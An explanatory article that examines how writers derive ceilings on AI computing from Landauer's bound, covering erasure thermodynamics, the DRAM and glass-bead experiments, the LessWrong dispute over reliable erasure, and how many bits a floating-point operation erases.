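# Common errors in deriving AI compute ceilings from Landauer's bound

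## Landauer's bound and how it is turned into a ceiling on AI computing

Landauer's bound is the minimum heat that a computer releases when it erases information. It equals kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, the bound is roughly 3×10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the argument in 1961 and thought this amount negligible compared with the heat given off by the components of his day.

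Writers on the future of AI also use Landauer's bound to derive compute ceilings, which are claimed maximums of operations per joule, per second or in total. Training and running AI systems takes large amounts of electricity, nearly all of which ends as heat. If physics fixes a minimum of heat per operation, then dividing the energy supply by that minimum gives the maximum number of operations. Some authors use such ceilings to estimate how much better chips can still get, and some to argue that AI itself must stop improving at a certain point. None of this follows from the bound alone, which concerns erasures. An author has to add assumptions from outside thermodynamics to get from erasures to operations, and from operations to intelligence.

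### Bits, erasure and logical reversibility

A computer stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, in a physical state, such as the charge on a capacitor or the direction of a tiny magnet. *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (Landauer, 1961) uses a simpler picture, a particle in a landscape with two valleys. The bit is 0 when the particle is in the left valley and 1 when it is in the right. Heat constantly jostles the particle, and the hill between the valleys (the energy barrier) keeps it from crossing and changing the stored value.

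Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, whatever it held before, so that nothing left in the computer reveals the old value. Landauer called this operation RESTORE TO ONE. The argument depends on the condition "whatever it held before". If an operator knows that the particle is on the left, he can push it up the hill and brake it on the way down the other side, and in principle the braking returns all the energy that the push took. If he knows that the particle is already on the right, he leaves it alone. Neither routine has to use up any energy, but he needs a record of the bit to choose between them. As Landauer pointed out, a computer's circuits generally do the same thing to the data regardless of what the data are.

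Landauer showed that without friction, no single fixed push can bring the particle to the right-hand valley from both starting positions. The laws of mechanics also hold with time running backwards. In reverse, the push would have to take a particle at rest on the right to two different destinations, and a deterministic law allows only one. Friction makes the task easy because it lets the particle settle in the same place from either start, but it also releases heat.

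Landauer called such operations logically irreversible, meaning that their output does not determine their inputs. Turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 is logically reversible, because doing it again restores the original. The AND operation, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, is irreversible because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. Ordinary arithmetic is also irreversible, but what an addition erases depends on what the computer keeps. If it keeps only a sum of 7, the inputs may have been 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 4 by subtraction, so no information is lost.

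### Where kT ln 2 comes from

In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. For W equally likely arrangements, it is S = k ln W. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, apart from small chance fluctuations.

Take a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For each arrangement of the device that represents a 0 there is a matching arrangement that represents a 1, so forcing the device into the 1 state halves the number of arrangements open to it. Its entropy falls by

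k ln W − k ln (W/2) = k ln 2.

By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and therefore Q ≥ kT ln 2.

In a 2019 letter to the review Inference, Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan traced when heat appears in an idealized erasure. The operator first lowers the hill between the two valleys, and the particle begins to move through both. Its entropy rises by k ln 2, but no heat is released. The operator then tilts the landscape very slowly until the particle is in the chosen valley, puts the hill back and removes the tilt. Squeezing the particle from two valleys into one takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which leaves as heat. For a memory with N valleys, the same reasoning gives kT ln N.

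At 300 K (27 °C), the bound is 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 eV, per bit erased. A device that uses one watt, which is one joule per second, could therefore erase at most about 3.5×10²⁰ bits per second. The bound is proportional to temperature, so these figures hold only for a machine that gives off its heat at about 300 K.

Landauer attached two conditions that later users of the number often drop. His reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach the minimum, and the bits must be random. A row of bits that are all already 1 needs no resetting and need not release any heat. The minimum is also lower if one value is more common than the other or if neighbouring bits tend to agree, but only for a machine whose erasing routine exploits the pattern.

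Landauer also analysed an operation more complex than a reset. A machine holds three bits, p, q and r. In one cycle it copies r into both p and q, and puts "p AND q" into r. The machine still has three bits afterwards, but its eight equally likely starting states lead to only four final states, two with probability 1/8 each and two with probability 3/8 each, so the entropy falls by 1.19 bits. Landauer gave the minimum heat for this cycle as 1.18 kT, but his own probabilities give 0.82 kT. He seems to have calculated in bits and left out the factor ln 2. The error does not affect his argument. The example shows that counting a machine's bits before and after a step does not reliably show how many it has lost.

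### Experimental checks

Nobody measured the effect for half a century. In *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) recreated Landauer's two valleys by holding a glass bead two micrometres across in water with a laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second. This produced two wells with a barrier between them. At full laser power the barrier exceeded 8kT, enough to keep the bead in its well for about 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier to 2.2kT, dragged the bead towards one side by moving the cell of water around it, and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera and computed the heat from its path.

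They typically averaged over more than 600 cycles. In single runs the heat varied widely and was sometimes negative, meaning the bead had drawn heat from the water. The average fell as the cycles grew longer and levelled off at kT ln 2 for cycles lasting tens of seconds, as Landauer's argument requires. The success rate of erasure reached only about 95%, and they found that less complete erasure released less heat.

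Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, repeated the test at the Japanese company NTT on a device much closer to a computer chip than a bead in a laser trap. They used a silicon cell of the kind that makes up a computer's main memory, which stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and measured it with a sensor that could count single electrons. The heat from erasing the bit exceeded Landauer's bound in every measurement. The excess was largest when the erasure was most reliable, and erasing more slowly did not eliminate it.

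The group traces the excess to the shape of the cell's energy landscape. The bead has two wells, so a stored 0 and a stored 1 are both at rest. The capacitor has only one well, and once the writing voltage is off, either value sits partway up its side. The first stage of the next erasure lets the charge run down, which releases heat however slowly the erasure is done. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same limitation in much of modern electronics, because so many circuits consist of transistors and capacitors. Their result leaves kT ln 2 intact as a lower bound, but it means that some common devices cannot reach it, however well engineers build them.

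In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), the philosopher of physics John Norton objects that the usual proofs treat a stored bit, which stays where it is, as if it were wandering at random between its two states. He also objects that they ignore the entropy that must be created to stop thermal fluctuations from undoing each molecular-scale step. Wayne Myrvold's *Shakin’ All Over* (2020) had answered an earlier version of the second objection with a proof that accounts for fluctuations and an argument that they do not prevent a process from coming arbitrarily close to creating no entropy overall. The dispute matters less for a compute ceiling than it may seem to, because Norton's *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025) accepts a positive minimum dissipation for an erasure that leaves no trace of the old value, and the further dissipation he adds for suppressing fluctuations would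 lower the ceiling.

### The four steps from joules to capability

AI computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers at a stated precision, which is the number of bits that represent each number. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in large AI models, so a ceiling on AI computing is usually a ceiling on FLOP per joule.

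Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, derive one in a few lines. Their note, which the research organisation Forethought published, makes a good specimen because every figure is in the open. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Divide the energy by kT ln 2. One joule pays for about 3×10²⁰ bit erasures.
2. Divide by the erasures in one FLOP. An operation at 8-bit precision takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, which loses 8 bits; intermediate results lose a few more. The authors round to 10 erasures, and so arrive at 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
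3. Compare with present chips. These manage about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
4. Count that factor as room for AI to improve. The authors measure progress in "effective compute", a scale on which better software, better chips and more chips all count as multiples of computing power.

Davidson and colleagues call their piece a rough research note and the 10 erasures a ballpark figure. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that the present way of making chips has room for a gain of about 200 times, so about four of the 6.5 orders of magnitude would have to come from a different kind of technology. They also state that the limit applies only to irreversible operations, and that reversible computing, if it proves possible, could go beyond it. Readers who quote the 6.5 orders of magnitude as "the physical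 limit" leave out this condition.

A ceiling on AI computing holds only if any error in its figures favours the computer, whereas an ordinary estimate may err in either direction. If a figure is too pessimistic, a better machine could exceed the ceiling, so each line of the derivation needs to be checked for such figures.

Dividing by kT ln 2 assumes that each erasure uses the theoretical minimum energy and that the machine spends energy on nothing else. Both assumptions raise the calculated limit, so they are appropriate for a ceiling, even though the memory cells at NTT could not have operated at that minimum. The figure 3×10²⁰ also depends on assuming room temperature and random data, which can make the ceiling too low. A colder machine, or one that exploits regularities in its data, has a lower minimum per bit, so an author who wants a true maximum has to explain why neither would help.

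The figure of 10 erasures per FLOP is a judgement about how hardware works, not a result from physics. Counting two numbers in and one out assumes that the machine has no further use for the two inputs and discards them, and that a good circuit would erase hardly any other bits while computing the result. A true figure of 1,000 would lower the ceiling by two orders of magnitude, and 0.1 would raise it by the same factor.

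The effect of this choice is easy to see in an estimate that counts something other than FLOP. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, applies the same 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules per bit to the token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens corresponds to 16.6 bits per token, though each token of English text carries perhaps 3 to 5 bits of information. The paper uses 12 bits, which makes the minimum 3.4×10⁻²⁰ joules per token and puts present systems about 19 orders of magnitude above it, compared with the 6.5 that Davidson and colleagues found. The bound is the same in both estimates, and hardware has not changed enough to account for the twelve extra orders of magnitude. A large model carries out many billions of FLOP to produce one token, and a budget of 12 bits per token assumes that nearly all of that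 work erases nothing, while a budget of 10 bits per FLOP assumes that every operation erases information. Choosing between them requires knowing how much of its intermediate work a computer must erase.

The comparison with present chips rests on measurement, but it still requires that the 10¹³ FLOP per joule refer to the same 8-bit operations as the ceiling, and that the joules on both sides cover the same equipment. A processor alone achieves more FLOP per joule than a system whose memory and cooling are counted. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues put the energy of a logic operation in silicon at about a thousand times Landauer's bound, whereas *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, puts the energy use of modern computers at a billion times the bound. This million-fold gap can arise without any decline in chip efficiency, because "operation" can mean the switching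 of one logic gate or a whole instruction with everything it sets in motion. A ratio to the bound means little unless the author specifies which.

Equating FLOP with capability goes beyond physics. It assumes that a thousandfold increase in operations per joule makes an AI system proportionally more capable, and that the usefulness of an operation stays constant while everything else changes. Davidson and colleagues treat software improvements separately, so they do not claim that hardware alone determines how capable AI can become.

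In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) tie capability more directly to the bound. They look for conditions under which self-improving AI cannot reach infinite capability in a finite time. They take a computing facility's power supply, subtract the power lost in conversion or used for cooling, and divide the rest by kT ln 2. For a gigawatt of usable power at 300 K, this allows 3.5×10²⁹ erasures per second. They then multiply the erasure rate by a constant, σ_eff, rather than first converting it to a number of operations. They define σ_eff as the largest gain in capability per irreversibly processed bit, so the product limits how fast the system can improve.

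Thermodynamics gives the figure of 3.5×10²⁹ but does not determine σ_eff. A system that did more with each erased bit, or worked without erasing bits, would raise σ_eff and therefore the limit. The proof also doesn't depend on the size of Landauer's bound, kT ln 2. Anbar Jafari and colleagues rule out a runaway if the limit is finite and capability feeds back on its own growth no more than proportionally, so their theorem would still hold if kT ln 2 were a million times smaller.

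## The energy that erasing one bit must cost

Every compute ceiling of this kind starts from a figure for the heat released by erasing one bit. At room temperature, the figures used range from 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules, which is Landauer's bound, to about 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules, or one electron-volt (eV). Using the larger figure gives a ceiling 56 times lower. Mistakes in applying the formula explain a little of this spread, but most of it comes from a disagreement about whether a computer must lose all the energy that keeps a bit stable or only a small part of it.

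### Slips with the formula

The simplest error is using kT instead of kT ln 2. At 300 K, this gives 4.14×10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, which is 44% too high and makes the ceiling 31% too low. Landauer's abstract gave the minimum as "of the order of kT", which is correct as an order of magnitude. The difference matters only if an author quotes the result to two or three digits.

A more serious mistake, and a common one, is to say that storing, reading, copying or switching a bit requires kT ln 2 of energy, when only erasing it does. Landauer distinguished devices that hold a bit without using energy, such as thin magnetic films, from devices that use energy for as long as they hold it, such as the electronic flip-flop. The flip-flop uses energy because of its design, and memory in general doesn't require it.

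Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*, recount how Szilard and Brillouin thought that reading a bit must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy, and how Landauer attributed that loss to erasing instead. Lent and colleagues modelled copying and switching in small cells, where the position of two electrons represents a 0, a 1 or a neutral state that holds no data. To copy a 1 into a neutral cell, the operator raises an electric field that pushes the cell's electrons out of the neutral position. The charge in the neighbouring cell, which already holds a 1, makes the matching position lower in energy, so the electrons settle there. If the field rises slowly enough, the cell stays close to its lowest available energy and releases very little heat. When they solved the equations of motion for such cells in warm surroundings, they found an unavoidable loss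 only where a step erased a bit.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, make both errors in one sentence. They write that storing a bit requires a barrier of kT ln 2, but give its value at 300 K as 4×10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT. Neither error affects their result much, because they add one to two orders of magnitude for reliability and adopt a range of 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor switch, which is far too wide for a 44% error to matter. They also say that present chips lose most of a transistor's stored energy as heat because of the way CMOS (the transistor technology of nearly all processors) works, but that other designs could avoid the loss. They therefore claim their ceiling for conventional CMOS only.

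### Energy barriers and errors

The reason for adding one or two orders of magnitude is thermal noise. A bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or a corresponding energy difference between a right and a wrong signal. If this energy is E, the chance that noise produces an error in any one switch is roughly

p = exp(−E/kT).

Take a processor in which 5×10¹⁰ transistors each switch a billion times a second. That makes 5×10¹⁹ switches a second, or 1.6×10²⁷ a year. To keep errors down to one a year, the designer needs

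E = kT ln(1.6×10²⁷) ≈ 63 kT.

At 300 K this is 1.6 eV, about 90 times Landauer's bound. The logarithm makes reliability cheap once the barrier is fairly high, as other values for the same processor show:

| Energy E | In eV | Multiple of kT ln 2 | Chance of error per switch | Errors in the whole processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 kT | 0.018 | 1 | 1/2 | every second switch |
| 10 kT | 0.26 | 14 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 2×10¹⁵ a second |
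| 39 kT | 1.0 | 56 | 1.6×10⁻¹⁷ | 800 a second |
| 63 kT | 1.6 | 90 | 6×10⁻²⁸ | one a year |
| 92 kT | 2.4 | 133 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | one in 6 trillion years |

The engineer Michael Frank, who works on computers that recover their signal energy, used the same formula. In *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005), he doubted that the energy per bit would ever fall much below 1 eV in practice. He also argued that error-correcting codes would not reduce the energy needed, because a coded bit requires at least as much total energy as an uncoded one for the same reliability.

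The formula gives the energy that a bit must have, but not how much of it becomes heat. In present chips all of it does, because a circuit clears a 1 by connecting the charged wire to ground, and the stored energy heats the wire. Frank describes an alternative in which the circuit connects the wire to a supply that starts at the wire's own voltage and then falls steadily to zero over a time t. Most of the energy goes back to the supply. For a charge Q and a resistance R, the heat produced is Q²R/t, so doubling t halves it.

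This recovery is compatible with high reliability. Frank calculates that thermal errors alone force an average loss of only E × p per operation, where E is the signal energy and p is the probability that noise flips the bit, because the machine loses the signal energy only when a flip occurs. At 1 eV the loss is less than 10⁻¹⁵ kT, and it shrinks further as the barrier grows.

However, the bit in Frank's example must have a known value before it is cleared, because the supply has to start at the same voltage as the wire. Erasing a bit of unknown value still dissipates at least Landauer's kT ln 2. Frank's lecture slides, *The Future of Computing* (2005), accordingly list two separate limits, roughly 100 kT for the energy of a reliable bit and 0.7 kT for the heat of an erasure.

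### The dispute over reliable erasure

In 2023, users of LessWrong, a web forum with many writers on AI, argued at length about these two limits. The argument began with *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell's essay on how close the human brain comes to physical limits. Cannell wrote that kT ln 2 applies only at the "useless limit of 50% success/error probability or infinite transition time". He estimated that reliable switching at a useful speed takes about 1 eV.

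If anything, 1 eV is low for a conventional chip. Cannell estimated that a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, would make about two errors a month if it worked at 1 volt with one electron per transistor. At the 5×10¹⁹ switches a second assumed above, the formula gives 800 errors a second for 1 eV. Cutting that to two a month would take about 1.5 eV.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil objected that Cannell had relied on a part of Frank's paper where Frank temporarily assumes that the computer throws away the whole signal energy. Frank drops this assumption in the next part. A computer can recover the barrier energy, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the erasure.

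Cannell answered that any conventional computer does lose all of it, and that he had been writing about conventional computers throughout. When another commenter complained that "thermodynamic limits" suggests something much stronger, he agreed that he should always add that qualification. But later in the same exchange he repeated his broader claim that an erasure at kT ln 2 needs nearly infinite time and succeeds only half the time.

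The entropy argument behind Landauer's bound rules out the part about working half the time. Suppose that an erasure of a random bit fails with probability ε. The bit then keeps some of its randomness, and the minimum average heat is

Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)].

For ε = 1/2 the bracket is zero, because a procedure that leaves the bit as random as before erases nothing and need not release any heat. The minimum is 0.49 kT at a failure rate of 5%, and at 10⁻¹⁵ it is kT ln 2 to within one part in a trillion. Greater reliability therefore raises the minimum from zero towards kT ln 2, but never above it. In the 2012 experiment, slowly erasing the glass bead's bit released only about kT ln 2 of heat on average, even though a barrier of more than 8 kT had protected the bit.

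The idea that an erasure at Landauer's limit is useless because it fails 50% of the time seems to come from a different calculation that gives the same number. In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (2003), Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues calculated how low an energy barrier can be before a bit's position becomes meaningless. They set the error probability to 1/2, obtained E = kT ln 2 and identified this with Landauer's limit. But Landauer's ln 2 comes from reducing two possible states to one, whatever the error rate. The two quantities differ in a memory with four valleys. Erasing it releases at least kT ln 4, or 1.39 kT. Its state becomes meaningless when the chance of being in a wrong valley reaches 3/4, which the barrier formula puts at kT ln(4/3), or 0.29 kT.

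Zhirnov and colleagues do support Cannell's narrower claim. They discuss irreversible logic, and say that the energy spent on crossing or lowering the barrier becomes heat "if the process is irreversible". Lent and colleagues disputed the Zhirnov group's wider conclusions about the limits of computing. They argued that phrases such as the energy "it takes to compute a bit" cause confusion because they don't distinguish energy that moves to another part of the circuit from energy that escapes into the surroundings.

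Landauer's 1961 paper, which Cannell also cited, contains a general bound and a more detailed model, and the two sides drew on different parts of it. In the model, a force lowers one valley by an energy 2Δ relative to the other. The particle crosses the hill with the help of thermal noise and loses 2Δ as heat on the way down. The bit can switch about cosh(Δ/kT) times before noise is likely to destroy the stored information. A device that must switch 10¹⁵ times therefore needs a Δ of 35 kT and loses 70 kT whenever the particle changes valley. This is close to what Cannell had in mind. But Landauer warned that the relation between speed and heat in this model was "true only for a special model". His discussion of errors, which Cannell quoted, compares three ways such devices fail and doesn't derive a minimum for other methods of erasing. Landauer also expected fast devices of ordinary size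 to need much more than kT ln 2.

In *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023), DaemonicSigil used a simulation to find out whether a better method exists. A particle hops at random between states whose energies a controller can raise and lower, and each erasure is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻¹⁵. With Landauer's two valleys and a fixed hill, an erasure took about 20 kT on average. The better method uses four states in a row. The outer two represent 0 and 1, and the middle two start at a high energy and act as the barrier. The controller first lowers the middle states and raises the outer ones, so the particle moves inwards from whichever side it was on. With the barrier gone, the controller slowly raises one side until the particle has moved to the other. This method took 0.81 kT on average, compared with the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT.

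Lifting the state slowly saves energy because raising its energy takes work only if the particle is in it, and by the time the state is high the particle has almost certainly left. With a fixed hill, the controller has to lift the particle nearly to the top before it can escape.

Cannell objected that 0.81 kT is only an average over many trials, whereas a computer must erase each bit reliably. DaemonicSigil replied that the average is of the energy used, which varies from one erasure to the next, while the chance of failure is 10⁻¹⁵ every time. Cannell also argued that raising or lowering a barrier amounts to moving another bit, which must itself withstand noise, so the control mechanism would still need the 40 kT. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier follows the same schedule whatever the bit's value, so it contains no information to erase. A spinning wheel with electric charges fixed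 to its rim could produce such a schedule as the charges pass the particle. If every movement of a barrier created a new bit to erase, Landauer's own procedure would never end.

DaemonicSigil is right about the information, but the simulation leaves out whatever machinery produces the changing energies. If Norton is right about the entropy needed to suppress thermal fluctuations, that machinery would raise the energy required above kT ln 2 even in principle, though Myrvold's proof suggests it would not.

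Even if a device did dissipate all the energy that reliability requires, it could spread that loss over many bits. Suppose it treats 100 bits as a single system and raises every combination except 100 zeros by an energy ΔE. Once the system has settled, the chance of finding it in a wrong combination is about 2¹⁰⁰ × exp(−ΔE/kT). Reducing this chance to exp(−50) requires ΔE = 50 kT + 100 kT ln 2, or about 119 kT. If the device dissipates all of that energy, it still loses only about 1.2 kT per bit. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone could build a device in which 100 bits settle together.

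In some other tasks, accuracy does require creating entropy. *Thermodynamics of Classifiers* (Hasegawa, 2026) shows that a physical device that sorts inputs into two classes can do no better than guess if it creates no entropy. But the paper's bound gives little support to a figure of 40 kT. If entropy builds up at a steady rate, the bound no longer excludes perfect accuracy once the total for the two classes reaches about 5k.

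Cannell's most direct support was a statement by Frank that a reliable, irreversible device must dissipate about 1 eV per bit operation, "full stop, end of story". Frank later commented on *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, explaining that he had meant conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding its signal energy. He wrote that more complicated procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, though they generally take longer. He added that most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial.

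The physical limit is kT ln 2, while 1 eV is an engineering estimate for machines that dissipate their signal energy. With 10 erasures per FLOP, as Davidson and colleagues assume, the physical limit allows 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, and 1 eV per erasure allows 6×10¹⁷. Using 1 eV therefore reduces the possible improvement over present chips from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 4.8. It is a mistake to call 6×10¹⁷ FLOP per joule a thermodynamic limit, because thermodynamics permits more efficient machines. It is also a mistake to expect ordinary transistors to reach 3×10¹⁹. Slower operation alone won't close the gap, because the memory cells at NTT stayed above the kT ln 2 bound even when the experimenters erased them slowly.

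### Speed and temperature

Cannell was right that speed matters. An erasure reaches kT ln 2 only if the device stays close to thermal equilibrium, which takes unlimited time. For slow erasures, the average heat is about kT ln 2 + c/t, where t is the duration and c depends on the device. If c/t equals kT ln 2 for a one-nanosecond erasure, the total heat is twice the bound, and for a ten-nanosecond erasure it is 1.1 times the bound. DaemonicSigil's simulated erasure took about 1,200 times the characteristic time of a thermal hop. The rest of the computer need not wait for slow erasures, because a separate unit could erase discarded bits with many slow devices in parallel. Finite speed therefore limits how many erasures a given amount of hardware can do per second, and it lowers a ceiling per joule only if the builder cannot afford more hardware. The bound applies to average heat. Thermal fluctuations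 can make a single erasure release far more heat than the bound, even when it is slow, as Physics World notes in an article on work by John Goold and colleagues.

Colder hardware has a lower bound per erasure, but on Earth the refrigerator uses up the saving. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, gives a short proof. Let hardware at temperature T* release heat E, and let a refrigerator use work W to move this heat into surroundings at the higher temperature T. Total entropy must not fall, so

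(W + E)/T − E/T* ≥ 0, and therefore W + E ≥ E × T/T*.

Setting E to its minimum, kT* ln 2, makes T* cancel, so the total is again at least kT ln 2 at the temperature of the surroundings. At 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen, an erasure needs only 0.74×10⁻²¹ joules, but the refrigerator needs at least another 2.13×10⁻²¹, for a total of 2.87×10⁻²¹. Frank applies the same reasoning to the signal energy that conventional chips throw away, so cooling does not reduce their total energy use either. For very small switches, Zhirnov and colleagues find that cooling increases the total. Electrons can tunnel through a thin barrier without having the energy to cross it, and the extra barrier height needed to stop them does not shrink in the cold, while the energy needed for refrigeration grows. Only colder surroundings lower the bound. In deep space, at about 2.7 K, a joule could erase about 110 times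 as many bits as at 300 K, so a ceiling calculated for room temperature applies to computers on Earth, however cold their chips are, but not to computers in deep space.

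## How many bits a floating-point operation erases

Converting joules into FLOP also requires the number of bits that one FLOP erases. This number depends on what the machine keeps afterwards, which circuit does the arithmetic, how precise the numbers are and how predictable the data are. Published estimates range from one bit per operation to 4.3 billion, and the compute ceiling is inversely proportional to the estimate used.

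### A multiplication small enough to check

Take a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, a and b. Each number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which makes 16 possible pairs. Suppose all 16 are equally likely. The products are:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a = 1** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a = 2** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **a = 3** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

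In the general form that Wolpert and Kolchinsky (2018), in *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits*, take as their starting point, Landauer's bound applies to each bit by which the machine's entropy falls. Two random 2-bit numbers have an entropy of 4 bits. Among the products, 0 turns up in 7 cases out of 16, the values 2, 3 and 6 in two cases each, and 1, 4 and 9 in one case each. Their entropy is

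7/16 × log₂(16/7) + 3 × 2/16 × log₂ 8 + 3 × 1/16 × log₂ 16 ≈ 2.4 bits.

A machine that keeps only the product therefore loses 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 bits on average. A product of 9 can only come from 3 × 3, so no information is lost. A product of 6 leaves two possible input pairs, a loss of one bit, and a product of 0 leaves seven, a loss of 2.8 bits.

If the machine keeps both inputs and writes the product into blank memory, it loses no information. If it keeps only the product and a, it can work out b unless a is 0, because every row of the table except the first contains four different products. It loses the 2 bits of b when a is 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. With 8-bit numbers, the average loss is only 0.03 bits because a is rarely 0.

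The loss falls to 1.6 bits only if the machine uses the product to clear the inputs. When the product is 9, for example, both inputs must be 3, and clearing a known value has no minimum energy requirement. An ordinary register, the small memory that holds a number during a calculation, clears each of the four random input bits separately without using the product, so the loss rises to 4 bits.

The circuit also produces intermediate results. The standard design has four AND gates, which multiply each digit of a by each digit of b as in long multiplication, and two half adders. A half adder adds two bits and outputs a digit and a carry, using an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when its inputs differ, for the digit and an AND gate for the carry. The circuit therefore has eight gates with one output each. For 3 × 3, the four multiplying AND gates all output 1, and one of these outputs is the last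 digit of the product. One half adder adds the two middle results, 1 + 1, and gets digit 0 with carry 1. The other adds this carry to the remaining 1 and gets the same result. The product is 1001, which is 9 in binary.

In a conventional chip, each logic gate's output is a voltage on a wire, and the next multiplication overwrites it. If each overwritten output counts as one erased bit, the multiplication erases 8 bits, twice the 4 bits in its inputs.

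The eight outputs contain less information than this. An AND gate with random inputs outputs 1 only a quarter of the time, so its output holds 0.81 bits. The two carries are 1 only for 3 × 3 and hold 0.34 bits each. The sum over all eight outputs is 5.6 bits. But the outputs share some of this information (the two carries, for example, are always equal), so together they hold only 2.8 bits.

A conventional chip can't exploit either fact. Wolpert and Kolchinsky show that an eraser designed for evenly split bits produces more heat than the minimum when one value is more common, and that separate erasers working on related bits produce more heat than a single device that erases them together. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem with two people in different places who each hold a copy of the same random bit. If one clears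 her copy, she must release a full bit's worth of heat because she can't consult the other copy.

The same multiplication therefore has at least six defensible counts:

| What the machine does | Bits erased |
|---|---|
| Keeps both inputs and the product, and nothing else | 0 |
| Keeps the product and one input | 0.5 |
| Keeps only the product, and uses it to clear the inputs | 1.6 |
| Keeps the product, and clears each input bit separately | 4 |
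| Overwrites all eight gate outputs, with an eraser suited to each | 5.6 |
| Overwrites all eight gate outputs, with identical erasers | 8 |

The zero in the top row applies only while the machine has enough memory to keep its inputs after every operation. Memory eventually runs out, and the machine then has to erase the inputs or find some way to undo its earlier work.

### Counting by the width of the numbers

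The simplest rule is that each operation erases one bit. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) dates the assumption that every logic operation dissipates kT ln 2 to the 1950s and says later writers credited it to the mathematician John von Neumann. Landauer corrected the assumption in his 1961 paper.

Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) also records an argument that uses a rate of one FLOP per bit erased, in this case to estimate the computing power needed to match the human brain. The argument is that a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10²² bits a second, so matching it is unlikely to take more than 10²² FLOP per second. This is reasonable if one FLOP can do at least as much computational work as one bit erasure. A ceiling on FLOP per joule instead requires that each FLOP erase at least one bit, and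 the multiplication table above contains exceptions to this.

Other authors count the bits in the numbers themselves. Tkachenko gives about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per 32-bit FLOP as the result of a "naive application" of Landauer's bound, before deriving a different bound for neural networks. He doesn't show the calculation, but 32 × 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules is 0.9×10⁻¹⁹ joules, so he appears to count the bits of only one number. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil counts both inputs and puts the minimum for an 8-bit multiplication at less than 2 × 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues assume 10 erasures per 8-bit FLOP, also based mainly on the widths of the numbers.

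For exact multiplication of whole numbers, all these figures exceed the information lost. In *The Average Amount of Information Lost in Multiplication*, Pippenger proved that if the inputs are random numbers from 1 to N and only the product survives, the loss grows extremely slowly, in proportion to log log N. Repeating the calculation above for 4-bit numbers gives 1.9 bits, compared with 1.6 for 2-bit numbers. For 32-bit numbers, Pippenger's inequality limits the loss to less than 9 bits.

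Floating-point hardware loses more because it rounds. The exact product of two 32-bit numbers can have 64 bits, and the hardware cuts it back to 32. If the inputs are random, 64 bits go in and at most 32 come out, so at least 32 bits are lost. Rounding accounts for at least 23 of them. Counting by width is therefore a fair estimate for a machine that rounds its result and then discards both inputs, but only if the inputs are random. Real data are usually more predictable, which lowers the count.

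Pippenger also found that the loss can be zero for nearly random inputs. Suppose a is always a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and b is always a prime that leaves a remainder of 3. The product then has only one possible pair of factors, which can be told apart by their remainders. But a machine would have to factor the product to make use of this. Condon and colleagues note that if a function is easy to compute but hard to invert, no efficient machine can reversibly replace its input with its output. The information lost is therefore a lower limit on the erasures, but a practical machine may be unable to reach it.

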